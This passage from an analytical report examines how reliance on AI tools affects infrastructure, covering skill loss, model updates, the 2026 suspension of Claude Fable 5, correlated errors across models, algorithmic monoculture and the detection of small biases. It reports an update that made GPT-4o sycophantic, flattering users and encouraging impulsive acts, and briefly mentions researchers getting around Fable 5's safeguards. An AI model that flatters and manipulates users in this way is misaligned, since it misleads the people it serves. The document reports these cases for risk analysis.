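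The distinction between attention and ability matters for infrastructure because a loss of ability would last much longer than a lapse in attention. A lapse in attention would do most harm in the first hours after a tool fails, and staff could recover from it quickly. Doctors perform colonoscopies all the time, but a control-room operator might need to restore power by hand only once or twice in a career, so disuse could do more damage in control rooms than in either colonoscopy study.

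Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, argue that losing some of a skill isn't necessarily bad. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and can focus on something else. They call this "skill reallocation", and consider it unsafe only when institutions fail to preserve the skills people need when the tool is missing or wrong. They recommend recording performance with and without AI separately and scheduling regular practice with the AI switched off. A control room could do the same in a simulator, where mistakes would not cut off any customers.

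### What an update changes

An update that makes a model more accurate gives people good reason to accept more of its output. A reviewer who handles 50 cases a day sees two or three errors a day if the model is wrong 5% of the time. If an update cuts the error rate to 1%, the reviewer sees one error every two days. Checking starts to feel like a waste of time, and the reviewer gets less practice at spotting errors.

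Disagreeing with the model also becomes harder. Allan Tucker, another expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, notes that a professional who wrongly overrules an AI system has to defend that decision, so agreeing may feel safer. The decision is harder to defend when the model has a better record. Managers will probably give the improved model more to do. A system that checks whether outage requests name the right equipment might begin to propose dates for the work, and the staff who used to negotiate those dates would move on to other jobs.

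After an update, more errors can get past reviewers at first, even if the new model is more accurate. Imagine that an old model makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases, 16 of which are misread dates. The reviewers know this weakness, so they check every date and catch 15 of the 16. They also catch one of the other four errors, so four of the 20 get through. The new model makes only 12 errors, but none involve dates, and they occur where the reviewers aren't used to looking. If the reviewers catch three, nine get through, which is more than twice as many as before, even though the new model makes 40% fewer errors. The reviewers may eventually learn the new weaknesses, but the next update may change them again.

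An organisation's tests of one version may therefore be a poor guide to the next, even if both have the same name. In April 2025, for example, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o sycophantic, or overly agreeable. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. It was then a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

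In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained what went wrong. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so this reward may have encouraged flattery. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

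The updated model then did well on OpenAI's standard sets of questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Because people tend to enjoy flattery, a test of what users like could not reveal the model's sycophancy. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the update because of the good results, despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

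OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night the company changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the year after its launch in May 2024, all under the same name, so an organisation that had tested the model at launch was using something quite different a year later. OpenAI expected the April 2025 update, which made the model more sycophantic, to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. A government office that used ChatGPT to summarise public comments the weekend after that release could have received, without warning, summaries too favourable to the office's own proposal. OpenAI's account of the update includes no such case.

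The problem came to light within days because the change was obvious and a huge number of people used the model. A utility's private tool might have thirty users, who wouldn't notice a small change in how it ranks outage requests. The utility would have to find the change itself, for example by testing every new version on a few hundred past requests with known right answers.

An organisation could also insist on a fixed version and decide for itself when to update. At the conference panel that Khuhro describes, grid specialists rejected retraining models continuously on live data, because control rooms need results they can reproduce and validate. But an old version lacks later corrections, and its supplier may eventually stop supporting it. Retesting also takes people who can judge the right answer without the tool, and an organisation that has let the old method lapse may have few of them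 left.

### The sudden loss of Claude Fable 5

Organisations can also lose access to a model, as Anthropic's customers did in June 2026. The company had launched Claude Fable 5 and the more powerful Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later the US government ordered it to block access for all foreign nationals, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify weaknesses in software. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

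Users lost access to Fable 5 within hours of the US government's order to suspend it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives the time of the order as 5:21 p.m. Eastern. Willison (2026), a software developer, had a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. It got its last reply just before 9:58 that evening and an error a minute later. NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown* reports that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, so either the 90 minutes began later in the evening or some users kept access longer than others.

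Willison received an error message with instructions to use Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. The order did not affect any of the company's other models, so users had an immediate fallback. If an older model let the invented review team handle 400 cases a day instead of 500, the backlog would grow by 100 cases a day. Over the suspension's roughly 12 working days, it would reach 1,200 cases, compared with 4,800 if the team had worked by hand.

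NDTV lists customer support, software development and decision support among the work that companies now build on AI models. Chandrakant Agrawal, who runs the Indian software company AppSquadz, told NDTV that a company that loses access to such a model loses more than a feature, because it may have redesigned whole processes around the model. In Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence*, another executive, Ashish Tandon of Indusface, described a technology that hundreds of millions of people had already used and run in production. That is hard to believe of a model that was three days old, and Business Standard also says that Indian developers and companies had only recently begun to experiment with the two models.

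Fable 5's customers had hardly had time to adjust their deadlines to it, or to forget how to work without it, when they lost access. The episode is good evidence of how quickly access can disappear, but it is a poor test of dependence. Withdrawing a model that companies had used every day for two years would be a much harder test.

The affected users in these reports were developers and companies, and none was a power grid, exchange or hospital. This is only weak evidence that infrastructure was unharmed, because an operator has little reason to publicise a problem it worked around. Some organisations connected with infrastructure may well have lost a tool. After the suspension, Mythos 5 was available only to a limited number of vetted American organisations involved in cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude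 Fable 5 & Mythos 5* reports that the government approved the return of access for some American organisations on 26 June, two weeks after the order. If an electricity company was using the model to find weaknesses in its software, the delay would have left them unrepaired for longer without affecting the supply of power.

Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new filter that sends prompts resembling the technique in the Amazon report to Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic did not change the underlying model, but if the filter catches a security engineer's legitimate request, the answer will now come from an older model. Tests that the engineer ran on such requests in June would no longer apply.

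Companies often use a second cloud provider to protect themselves against a failed data centre, but this would not have helped, because the suspension removed Fable 5 from Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as well as Anthropic's own. Only a different model could serve as a fallback, and if many organisations switch to the same one at once, it may slow down for all of them.

The supplier's technical reliability also made no difference, since the models were working when the order arrived. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, connects the restrictions with the Pentagon's earlier decision to flag Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, whereas The Tech Portal and The Free Press Journal trace them to the Amazon report. On either account, a utility that had carefully assessed Anthropic's finances, security and record of outages would not have predicted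 the order.

### Updates that make a tool easier to replace

New models can also make organisations less dependent on old ones. Ramp, a payments company, has data on AI spending by more than 70,000 American businesses. In that data, Fable 5's share of spending on Anthropic's products stopped growing at 11%, according to 24tv.ua's *Користувачі масово відмовляються від найкращих продуктів Anthropic на користь дешевих аналогів*, a Ukrainian news report. Businesses kept the expensive model for their hardest problems and gave routine work to cheaper ones, including older Anthropic models and Chinese models that anyone can download.

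One of the cheaper alternatives was Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released on 24 July at half Fable 5's price. In *Lacnejší model Anthropicu predbehol jeho vlajkovú loď*, a Slovak blog post written with the help of AI, Sečkár says that businesses were spending more on Opus 5 than on Fable 5 within a month. Changing models used to mean rewriting instructions, repeating tests and negotiating a new contract. According to Sečkár, an engineer may now only have to change the model's name in one line of a configuration file.

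Models have become easier to replace, but this progress may not extend very far into infrastructure. Ramp's figures leave out large corporations that manage their spending through other payment providers, and many utilities and banks are probably in that group. According to Sečkár, the businesses that left Fable 5 mostly moved to another Anthropic model, so they still depended on the same supplier. Being able to switch models with a one-line change also doesn't mean the new model is suitable. A marketing department might be fine skipping the tests, but a grid operator that switched its outage reviews to an untested model overnight would be replacing a missing tool with one whose errors nobody knew.

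Shared data formats make it easier to test AI tools and switch between them. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory bases its experimental grid agents on the Common Information Model, an open standard for describing equipment, network connections and measurements. If two suppliers' tools both read data in this form, a utility can run them on the same cases, compare the answers and keep one as a backup. Without a shared format, its engineers might need months to convert data first, a strong incentive to keep the tool they already have.

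An operator can also run a model on its own computers. EPRI is studying this option with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Neither a supplier nor a government can switch such a copy off remotely, and it does not change until the operator installs a new version. But the operator has to maintain the model and its hardware, which takes skills that a small water company is unlikely to have. CAISO's tool, by contrast, runs only in the data centres of its supplier, OATI, which also provides the outage-management software that the tool is part of. This may well be convenient and secure, but CAISO would find it harder to replace one without the other.

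None of these measures restores the ability to work without AI. An organisation that uses three interchangeable models to review 500 cases a day can keep working if it loses one model, but it still can't review 500 cases by hand. It depends less on each supplier but just as much on AI. For many organisations that is sensible, provided the three models are unlikely to fail or make the same mistakes at the same time.

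## What happens when many organisations use the same or interacting models

Organisations across a sector can all lose service at once if they share an AI supplier, and can all make the same mistake if they share a model. Organisations with different models can also react to one another's decisions and produce a result that none of them wanted. Using more varied models makes shared mistakes less likely, but doesn't necessarily prevent harmful interactions between them.

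### Why shared errors don't average out

In a hypothetical grid, 100 local electricity suppliers each forecast demand of about 1,000 MW from their own customers. Each forecast has a typical error (standard deviation) of 30 MW and is as likely to be too high as too low. If the errors are independent, one supplier's surplus mostly covers another's shortage, and the typical error in the 100,000 MW total is only 300 MW. If the errors tend to go the same way, most suppliers run short at the same time and have little surplus to share.

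The correlation r measures this tendency. It is 0 for independent errors and 1 for errors that always move together. If each of N errors has a standard deviation of s, and every pair has a correlation of r, the variance of their average (the square of its standard deviation) is:

s²[r + (1 − r)/N]

This result comes from adding the N individual variances of s² to the N(N − 1) pairwise terms of rs² and dividing by N², which gives s²[r + (1 − r)/N]. The term (1 − r)/N shrinks as more organisations join, but r does not.

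| Correlation (r) | Standard deviation of the average of 100 errors | Typical error in the grid's total | Independent forecasts that would do as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10s | 300 MW | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.33s | 990 MW | 9 |
| 0.3 | 0.55s | 1,660 MW | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.90s | 2,690 MW | 1 |

If forecast errors have a correlation of 0.3, the grid needs more than five times as much reserve to cover them as it would if they were independent. Adding thousands more suppliers would hardly help, since the standard deviation can't fall below 0.55s. Any bias shared by all the forecasts adds to this error and doesn't shrink at all as suppliers are added.

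Suppliers' errors are already correlated partly because many suppliers use the same weather forecasts. The added danger from AI depends on how much more alike it makes those errors.

### How often language models make the same mistake

Most measurements concern language models answering test questions, not tools in control rooms or banks. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. They counted only questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly, because good models naturally agree on right answers. One set had 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options, so two models choosing among those at random would agree a third of the time. Pairs of the 71 models tested agreed 60% of the time on average. On another set, with 349 models and usually nine wrong options, they agreed 42% of the time,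 compared with 13% for random choice.

Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or shared a basic design. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when their companies and designs differed. An organisation that buys the best model from each of two suppliers may therefore get less variety than it expects. In one extreme case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

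Some of this agreement may come from the tests. A wrong option can tempt anyone, or the answer key may be wrong. Models that don't know the answer may also favour a particular letter. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) compared 24 models and found such a preference, but the finding depended on one very small model. Letter preference therefore probably explains little of the agreement among strong models.

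The formula uses a correlation, not an agreement rate. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured how correlated leading models' errors were when they judged which of two answers was better. The average correlation was 0.42 between models from different suppliers, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's own Gemini models. Six judges with a correlation of 0.42 provide only about as much evidence as two independent ones. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) is more encouraging about combining models. It tested five models on 500 calculation problems and found that the correlations between models in which problems they got right ranged from 0.38 to 0.65, so each model could solve some problems that others could not.

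Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports a higher correlation, 0.77, between the errors of older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that estimated the chances of 568 real events. All three tended to overestimate the chance that something would happen. The correlation also partly reflects luck. If an event with a true chance of 10% happens, even flawless forecasters will all have erred in the same direction, because they will all have given it only 10%. Whatever the cause, averaging three forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 reduces the typical error by only about 8%.

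Asking a model the same question repeatedly removes only part of its error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) divided a model's error on each question into its average error and the variation between its answers. When 15 small models made rough numerical estimates, the variation was almost uncorrelated between models, but the average errors had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69, by measures that limit the influence of extreme cases. Combining many models hardly reduced this shared error in most of the tests.

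Majority voting among models has the same weakness. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but majority voting did not always select it. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and made independent errors, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time. A legislative drafter who asks several models about a clause therefore shouldn't treat their agreement as strong evidence.

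A less accurate model may sometimes be better than a more accurate one for checking a strong model's work. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the correlation between the errors of leading models and those of weaker models with downloadable weights was only 0.07. A utility could use a weaker but different model to check a strong one, provided its objections were right often enough to be worth reading.

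Shared errors also do harm only if people adopt them. Spiro looked for this on Metaculus, a public forecasting website. On 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, people's forecasts later moved towards those of the language models. But they were also moving towards the true outcome, and after accounting for that, Spiro found no clear sign that the models had influenced them. The study would probably have missed a small effect. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy them. Overworked staff checking outage requests might have more reason to copy a model.

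### When a better tool leaves its users worse off

"Algorithmic monoculture" occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a region's harvest if every field has the same crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that monoculture can do harm without any such shock, even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces.

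Their model is about hiring. In an invented example, two utilities each want one engineer, and the three candidates are worth 100, 20 and 0 to either utility. A sound ranking lists them in that order, while a faulty one moves the best candidate to last place. If each utility uses its own assessor, each ranking is faulty 40% of the time, independently of the other. If both use the same commercial tool, they get the same ranking, which is faulty only 20% of the time. One utility, chosen at random, hires first, and the other takes the highest remaining candidate on its list.

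| How the utilities choose | Average value of the engineer each hires |
|---|---|
| Both use their own assessors | 52 and 52 |
| Only one uses the tool | 64 with the tool, 48 without |
| Both use the tool | 50 and 50 |

Each utility does better with the tool whatever the other does, since 64 is more than 52 and 50 is more than 48. But when both use it, both are worse off than before, at 50 instead of 52. Both utilities overlook the best engineer 20% of the time with the shared tool, compared with 16% with separate assessors. This is because with separate assessors, both overlook the engineer only when both rankings are faulty.

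Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions, some algorithm more accurate than the human assessors would create this trap, however accurate the assessors are. The first condition is that when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, a list's top choice is on average better than its second choice. The second is that an employer that hires second does better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. A much better tool avoids the problem; in the example, both utilities gain if the tool is faulty less than 16% of the time.

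The trap also requires competition for the same scarce thing, such as engineers or underpriced shares. If 100 water companies use the same improved leak detector, each finds more of its own leaks without taking anything from the others. They may all miss the same kind of leak, but they are still better off with the detector. Even where organisations compete, the loss may be limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the maximum loss of total welfare in a different model of a hiring market, and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk. It leaves open how large the loss could be in other models of monoculture.

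Some individuals can be worse off even if the overall result is no worse. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the quarter of applicants its language model ranked highest. If the firms had chosen applicants at random, fewer than 1% would have had no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% had none. All the firms were filling the same job, so some of these applicants may simply have been unsuitable. A business that needs a loan could face the same problem if every bank it approaches uses a similar model, because rejection by one bank would make rejection by the next more likely.

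### What financial regulators know about shared suppliers

The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) sets out three main criteria that regulators could use to recognise a dangerous dependence on AI suppliers. A service is critical if losing it could seriously damage an institution's essential operations, its survival or its ability to meet legal duties. Concentration means that many institutions rely on one supplier or a few. Substitutability is how easily they could replace the service. A problem on one criterion alone is not necessarily dangerous. For example, many institutions might use the same chatbot to draft office emails, but the chatbot would not be critical. A fraud detector that most banks use and could not replace for months would be a danger on all three criteria.

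Institutions with different direct suppliers can still depend on the same companies further down the supply chain. The Financial Stability Board describes five layers behind generative AI: chips, cloud computing, training data, pre-trained models and the applications that people use. Two banks could buy applications from different companies and later discover that both use the same model in the same cloud. Some technology companies also sell several layers together, which can make each layer harder to replace. In the British survey of 2024, the three model suppliers that firms named most often accounted for 44% of all mentions, up from 18% in 2022. However, firms rated only about 16% of their AI uses from outside suppliers as highly important.

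The report draws on a survey with 28 responses, nearly all from national authorities. Many of these authorities ask firms about their AI suppliers, but they know much less about what a failure would do.

| What authorities need to know | Possible measure | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Criticality | Registers of AI services behind essential operations | Assessments that don't depend on firms' own judgement |
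| Concentration | Number of critical services that rely on one supplier | A clear view of the suppliers' own suppliers |
| Substitutability | Cost and time needed to switch | In-depth studies, of which there is little evidence |
| Similar behaviour in markets | Number of institutions using each model or data source | Any direct measure of how the models interact |

Fewer than half of the authorities collect such data every year, and none do so more often. An annual survey could easily miss a change like the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released and withdrew within days.

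Counting suppliers also doesn't measure shared mistakes. If twenty banks each ran the same downloadable model on their own computers, no single supplier could cut them all off, but they would all inherit the model's errors. Twenty banks using very different models in one cloud could all lose service at once, even if they had little else in common. Regulators would need to count both the companies that provide a service and the models inside it. The Financial Stability Board also warns that using too many suppliers can make an institution's systems hard to manage.

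As of October 2025, the Financial Stability Board had found little evidence that AI had made markets move together, and institutions seemed to make only limited use of generative AI in critical work. The Board cites a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2024), who compared trading during ChatGPT outages with trading at other times and found differences in trading volume, in how much prices varied and in the spread between buying and selling prices. Outages are useful for this comparison because they interrupt many users at once, usually for reasons unrelated to the stock market. The result suggests that enough investors already relied on ChatGPT to affect trading, but not that it led them all to the same mistakes.

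### A simulated grid that gets stuck

Organisations can also cause trouble for one another when their forecasts are right. Suppose the owners of many large batteries use unrelated programs, which all correctly predict that the price of electricity will peak at six o'clock. If the owners all plan to sell at six, the price at six falls and the peak moves to seven, which makes the forecasts wrong.

RAND, an American research organisation, has simulated interactions between operators on a grid. The model in Tapia, Colbert-Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, has two kinds of operator. Generators choose how much power to produce. Load aggregators, which manage electricity use for groups of customers, choose how much demand to take on. The measure of total welfare is:

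aggregators' benefits − generators' costs − λ × |demand − supply|

Demand includes power lost in the network, and λ is a large number, so any mismatch between supply and demand carries a heavy penalty. Each operator's payoff is its benefit or cost, minus the same penalty. Anything that raises one operator's payoff therefore raises total welfare by the same amount, so operators have no reason to lower total welfare for their own gain.

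In each round the program picks one operator at random to revise its decision, unless a simulated communication fault has cut that operator off. The operator chooses an option with a probability proportional to e^(T × payoff). It usually picks one of the best options but occasionally a bad one, and a higher T makes bad choices rarer. Tapia and colleagues gave some operators one of four advantages that AI might provide:

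- They could evaluate every possible level of power, while other operators considered only levels close to their current one.
- They got more frequent turns to revise their decisions.
- They were half as likely to be cut off by a fault.
- They had a higher T, so they chose the best option more reliably.

The researchers tested these separately, with between one and about a dozen AI-enabled operators of each kind, and ran each version 50 times for 1,000 rounds. Only the wider range of options led to a worse outcome. With few AI-enabled operators, total welfare rose slowly to nearly its best level and stayed there. With more, it rose faster, but in a growing number of runs it then dropped to a much lower level and tended to stay there. The text and captions are inconsistent about whether the grid was still stable with three AI-enabled operators of each kind or with six, so the study gives no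 exact tipping point.

The drop begins with a bad choice. A generator that can choose any output level might cut from 500 MW to 50 MW, and the next operator may not correct this, either because it can make only small changes or because it makes a mistake of its own. Operators without AI could move only to nearby levels, such as from 500 MW to 480 MW. They steadied the grid because others could easily correct mistakes that small.

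| Operators that can evaluate every option | Total welfare late in the runs, in the model's units (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| None, with AI's other advantages kept | About −970,000 |
| A few | About −15,000 |
| Many | Near 0 in some runs, about −4,500,000 in others |
| All, as in the original model | Near 0 in some runs, about −4,500,000 in others |

The last row makes the result less specific to AI than it first appears. The simulation adapts a model by Wang and colleagues (2020) in which every operator can evaluate every option. Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce that model's published results, and some runs of their own copy also fell to the low level. Their "AI-enabled" operators are the original model's ordinary operators, and Tapia and colleagues added a limit on the other operators. The simulation is therefore better evidence about the danger of large, sudden changes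 than about AI itself. The first row suggests that limiting every operator also has a drawback.

This working paper has not been peer reviewed and tests only one algorithm. Its model does not include overloaded power lines or blackouts. It also lacks a central operator like PJM, which schedules many power stations together and could correct several at once. The model may be closer to a market where battery owners each decide when to charge and sell. Tapia and colleagues recommend human oversight, limits on the actions an AI system can take, or keeping it to less critical parts of the grid. One simple limit would be a cap on how far a program can change a power station's output in one step, which would also contain the effects of human mistakes.

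### German petrol stations

The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where automatic pricing software became widely available in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) examines how the software affected stations' margins, the difference between what a station charges for fuel and what it pays.

The researchers had no list of the stations that had bought the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. Most of these changes occurred around the time the software became widely available. Stations that adopt it may also differ from those that don't. A station might buy it because local competition is already weakening, in which case its margin would have risen anyway. To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from decisions by its brand's headquarters,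 which is less likely to be responding to one station's local market.

Margins rose after stations adopted the software, but not at stations without local competitors. If the software had simply been better at predicting what drivers would pay, those stations should have gained too. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them had adopted the software. An earlier working paper by Assad put the increase at 28% in two-station areas where both stations had the software, with no change where only one did. On a margin of 8 cents a litre, a 28% increase would add just over 2 cents to the price.

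One would expect this pattern if the programs had learned to avoid competing, as trading algorithms did in simulations. The study can't show how they did it, because the researchers observed prices, not how the software set them. The researchers also had to estimate which stations had adopted the software, so they may have misclassified some. Petrol stations post their prices publicly and face the same few rivals every day, which makes it easier for programs to respond to one another than in a large stock market with many anonymous traders.

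A trial at one station would not have revealed the problem, because margins rose only after local rivals had adopted the software too. The RAND simulation was also stable when few operators used AI. A regulator that approves each company's software separately could therefore miss such problems. To detect them, it would have to test several companies' programs together, or compare markets with different numbers of adopters, as Assad and colleagues did.

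## How small biases add up, and how much data it takes to notice them

A regulator can also miss a bias in one company's software because it has too few cases to look at. How many it needs depends on the size of the bias compared with the ordinary variation in the software's errors.

### Why bias outgrows noise

Suppose a program orders treatment chemicals for a waterworks once a day. Its error is the amount it orders minus the amount the waterworks turns out to need. A simple model splits each day's error into two parts:

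error = b + noise

The bias b is the same every day, so over N days it adds up to Nb. The noise averages zero and has a daily standard deviation of s. If the days are independent, the noise partly cancels. Its variances add up to Ns², so its typical total is only s√N. The table uses a b of 1 kilogram and an s of 20 kilograms.

| Days | Total from bias | Typical total from noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 kg | 20 kg |
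| 100 | 100 kg | 200 kg |
| 400 | 400 kg | 400 kg |
| 10,000 | 10,000 kg | 2,000 kg |

On any one day, the noise is much larger than the bias. The accumulated bias equals the typical accumulated noise after N = (s/b)² days, where b is the daily bias and s is the standard deviation of the daily noise. Here s is 20 times b, so this takes 400 days, and after that the accumulated bias is larger.

### The number of cases a test needs

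To look for a bias, the waterworks would average the program's errors. The average of N errors is centred on b and has a standard deviation of s/√N. Under a conventional test, the waterworks would conclude that there is a bias if the average is more than 1.96 of these standard deviations from zero. If the program is unbiased, this test gives a false alarm 5% of the time.

The test should also have a good chance of catching a real bias, and 80% is the usual target. Since 80% of a bell curve lies above a point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre, b has to be 0.84 standard deviations beyond the limit:

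b = (1.96 + 0.84) × s/√N

Solving for N gives

N = 7.84 × (s/b)²

This is a standard result. *Calculation of sample sizes with normal distribution as a model*, a teaching note from Chalmers, a Swedish university, gives the general version for other error rates. Halving the bias quadruples the number of cases needed to detect it. The waterworks would then need 3,136 days, more than eight years, and by that time it would have bought about three tonnes too much.

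Suppose a forecast of hourly electricity demand runs 0.5% low on average, with noise of 3%. The ratio of noise to bias, s/b, is 6, so a test needs about 282 independent hours, less than 12 days, to detect the bias. But successive hours aren't independent. If a cold front makes the forecast too low at three o'clock, it will probably still be too low at four.

*A Comparison of Methods for Computing Autocorrelation Time* (Thompson, 2010) gives the correction, which is to multiply the number of hours by 1 plus twice the sum of the correlations between errors one hour apart, two hours apart and so on. If the correlation is 0.9 at one hour, 0.81 at two, 0.729 at three and so on, the sum is 9 and the factor is 19, so the test needs about 5,360 hours, or 223 days. If the correlation starts at 0.98 and fades in the same way, the factor is 99 and the test takes more than three years. Statisticians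 describe this loss of information as a smaller "effective sample size", which Stan's *Effective sample size* defines as the number of independent cases that would give an equally good estimate.

Real forecasts can have much larger biases than this. Möbius, Watermeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Energy System Models Using Better Load Forecasts*, examined the day-ahead forecasts that grid operators published for Germany and Luxembourg from 2016 to 2019. Actual demand was higher than forecast by an average of 881 megawatt-hours per hour, or 1.56% of demand, and the errors had a standard deviation of 2,150. By the formula, 47 independent hours would be enough to detect this bias, or about 37 days if the correlation is again 0.9. The published forecasts were still too low on average in all four years, so having enough data doesn't help unless someone checks it and acts on the result.

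The German bias also fell from 1,555 megawatt-hours in 2016 to 299 in 2018. On the same assumptions, a bias of the 2018 size would take more than a year to detect, and by then it might have changed. The forecasts were generally too low on weekdays and too high at weekends, especially on Saturdays, so the overall average understates the weekday bias. Möbius and colleagues cut the forecasts' mean squared error by 26% by using a simple model to predict each error from earlier ones and correcting for it.

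In a second example, execution software makes each order cost 1 basis point (0.01%) more than it should, while ordinary price movements make the measured cost vary by 50 basis points. The test needs 19,600 orders to detect the bias. A fund that places 20 orders a day would take almost four years to place that many. If investors trade $1 trillion through such software, the bias costs them $100 million.

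Even this assumes that the fund knows what each order should have cost. If it has to compare two brokers instead, both sets of results are noisy, and Chalmers's two-group version of the formula requires 39,200 orders with each broker, which would take the fund nearly 16 years.

Software updates make small biases even harder to notice. If the supplier changes the software every six months, each version handles only 2,500 of the fund's orders. By the same formula, the smallest bias that N cases will usually reveal is 2.8s/√N, which is 2.8 basis points for 2,500 orders. The fund could keep paying 1 basis point too much under one version after another without ever having enough data on any of them to detect it.

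**A slanted legal draft.** As a third example, suppose a language model drafts regulations that slightly favour large companies. The formula can't be applied here because there is no measured outcome to subtract from the draft, so neither b nor s has a value. A government could count how often the model's drafts favour large companies and compare that with the rate in drafts by people. This would measure the difference between the model and people, but it wouldn't show which was closer to the best rule, even with ten thousand more drafts.

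### How dividing the data hides a bias

Suppose 100 waterworks use the same ordering program, and each tests its own records from 50 independent days. Each has about a 6% chance of finding the bias, hardly better than the 5% chance of a false alarm. About six of the 100 would report a problem, compared with five if the program were unbiased. Anyone who saw those six reports would reasonably dismiss them as chance.

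Together the waterworks have 5,000 cases, well above the 3,136 they need, and a test on the combined records would find the bias 94% of the time. They could do this without sharing confidential records if each sent a regulator or trade association its number of cases, its average error and the standard deviation of its errors. The supplier may already have all its customers' records, but it has less reason than they do to publish an unflattering result.

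Pooling data from the waterworks reveals a bias only if they share it. If the program orders too much for half of them and too little for the other half, the errors could average out to zero. The noise also has to be independent. If it is correlated between organisations, 5,000 cases may give only as much information as a few hundred independent ones.

An organisation can divide its own data in the same way. A grid operator might have enough outage reviews to find a bias in total, but if it checks them separately by region, month and model version, each group may be too small to reveal it. Checking only the total could miss a bias that affects one region. Testing many groups also produces false alarms, because 20 tests at the 5% level will produce one on average even if there is no bias.

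### When a small bias does little harm

A bias that is hard to detect may also be too small to matter. In many systems one large error costs much more than several small ones, for instance because it forces a grid operator to start its most expensive power stations. If the cost of an error is proportional to its square, the average cost is proportional to b² + s². In the demand forecast, where the bias b is 0.5% and the noise s is 3%, the bias contributes 0.25 out of 9.25, or less than 3% of the cost, so the utility would gain far more from reducing the noise.

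Trading is different because costs add up. An investor who pays 50 basis points too much on one order and 50 too little on the next order of the same size has lost nothing, so over many orders the random errors average out and the bias remains.

Biases can also cancel out. If one supplier's forecast runs 10 megawatts high and another's runs 10 megawatts low in the same hour, the grid stays in balance. The timing matters, though, because a surplus in Germany on a Saturday is little use against a shortage on Monday unless someone can store the power.

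Safety margins absorb many of the biases that don't cancel. During winter storm Elliott, PJM had called up nearly 29,000 MW more than the demand it had forecast. A 0.5% bias would have changed that forecast by about 600 MW. PJM pays for this margin mainly to cover noise and power station failures, but the margin also covers small biases at no extra cost.

People also correct some biases. California's grid operators adjust the demand figures that go into their market software, and CAISO's *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026) calls these adjustments "load bias". They were larger in the hour-ahead and 15-minute markets than in the five-minute market during the hours when demand not met by wind and solar power was highest. Such adjustments can protect the grid from a biased forecast, but they also make the bias harder to find, because comparing only the adjusted figures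 with actual demand tests the software and the operators together.

Some biases are deliberate and sensible. According to *Reliable Grid Forecasting* (2026), forecasting demand too low typically costs a grid more than forecasting it too high. If an error on the low side costs ρ times as much as an equal error on the high side, costs are lowest when demand stays below the forecast a fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) of the time. For example, if it costs four times as much, that fraction is 80%. With noise of 3%, the forecast should then be about 2.5% above the middle of the likely range, which is five times the bias in the illustration above.

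A model could abuse this principle by inflating every forecast to look safe. *Reliable Grid Forecasting* proposes a "bias budget", a limit on how far the central forecast may run high. The limit is zero by default, and auditors can check it. A utility that chooses to forecast high should test its errors against the amount it chose, since a test against zero would only detect that deliberate bias.

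### When harm grows faster than the bias

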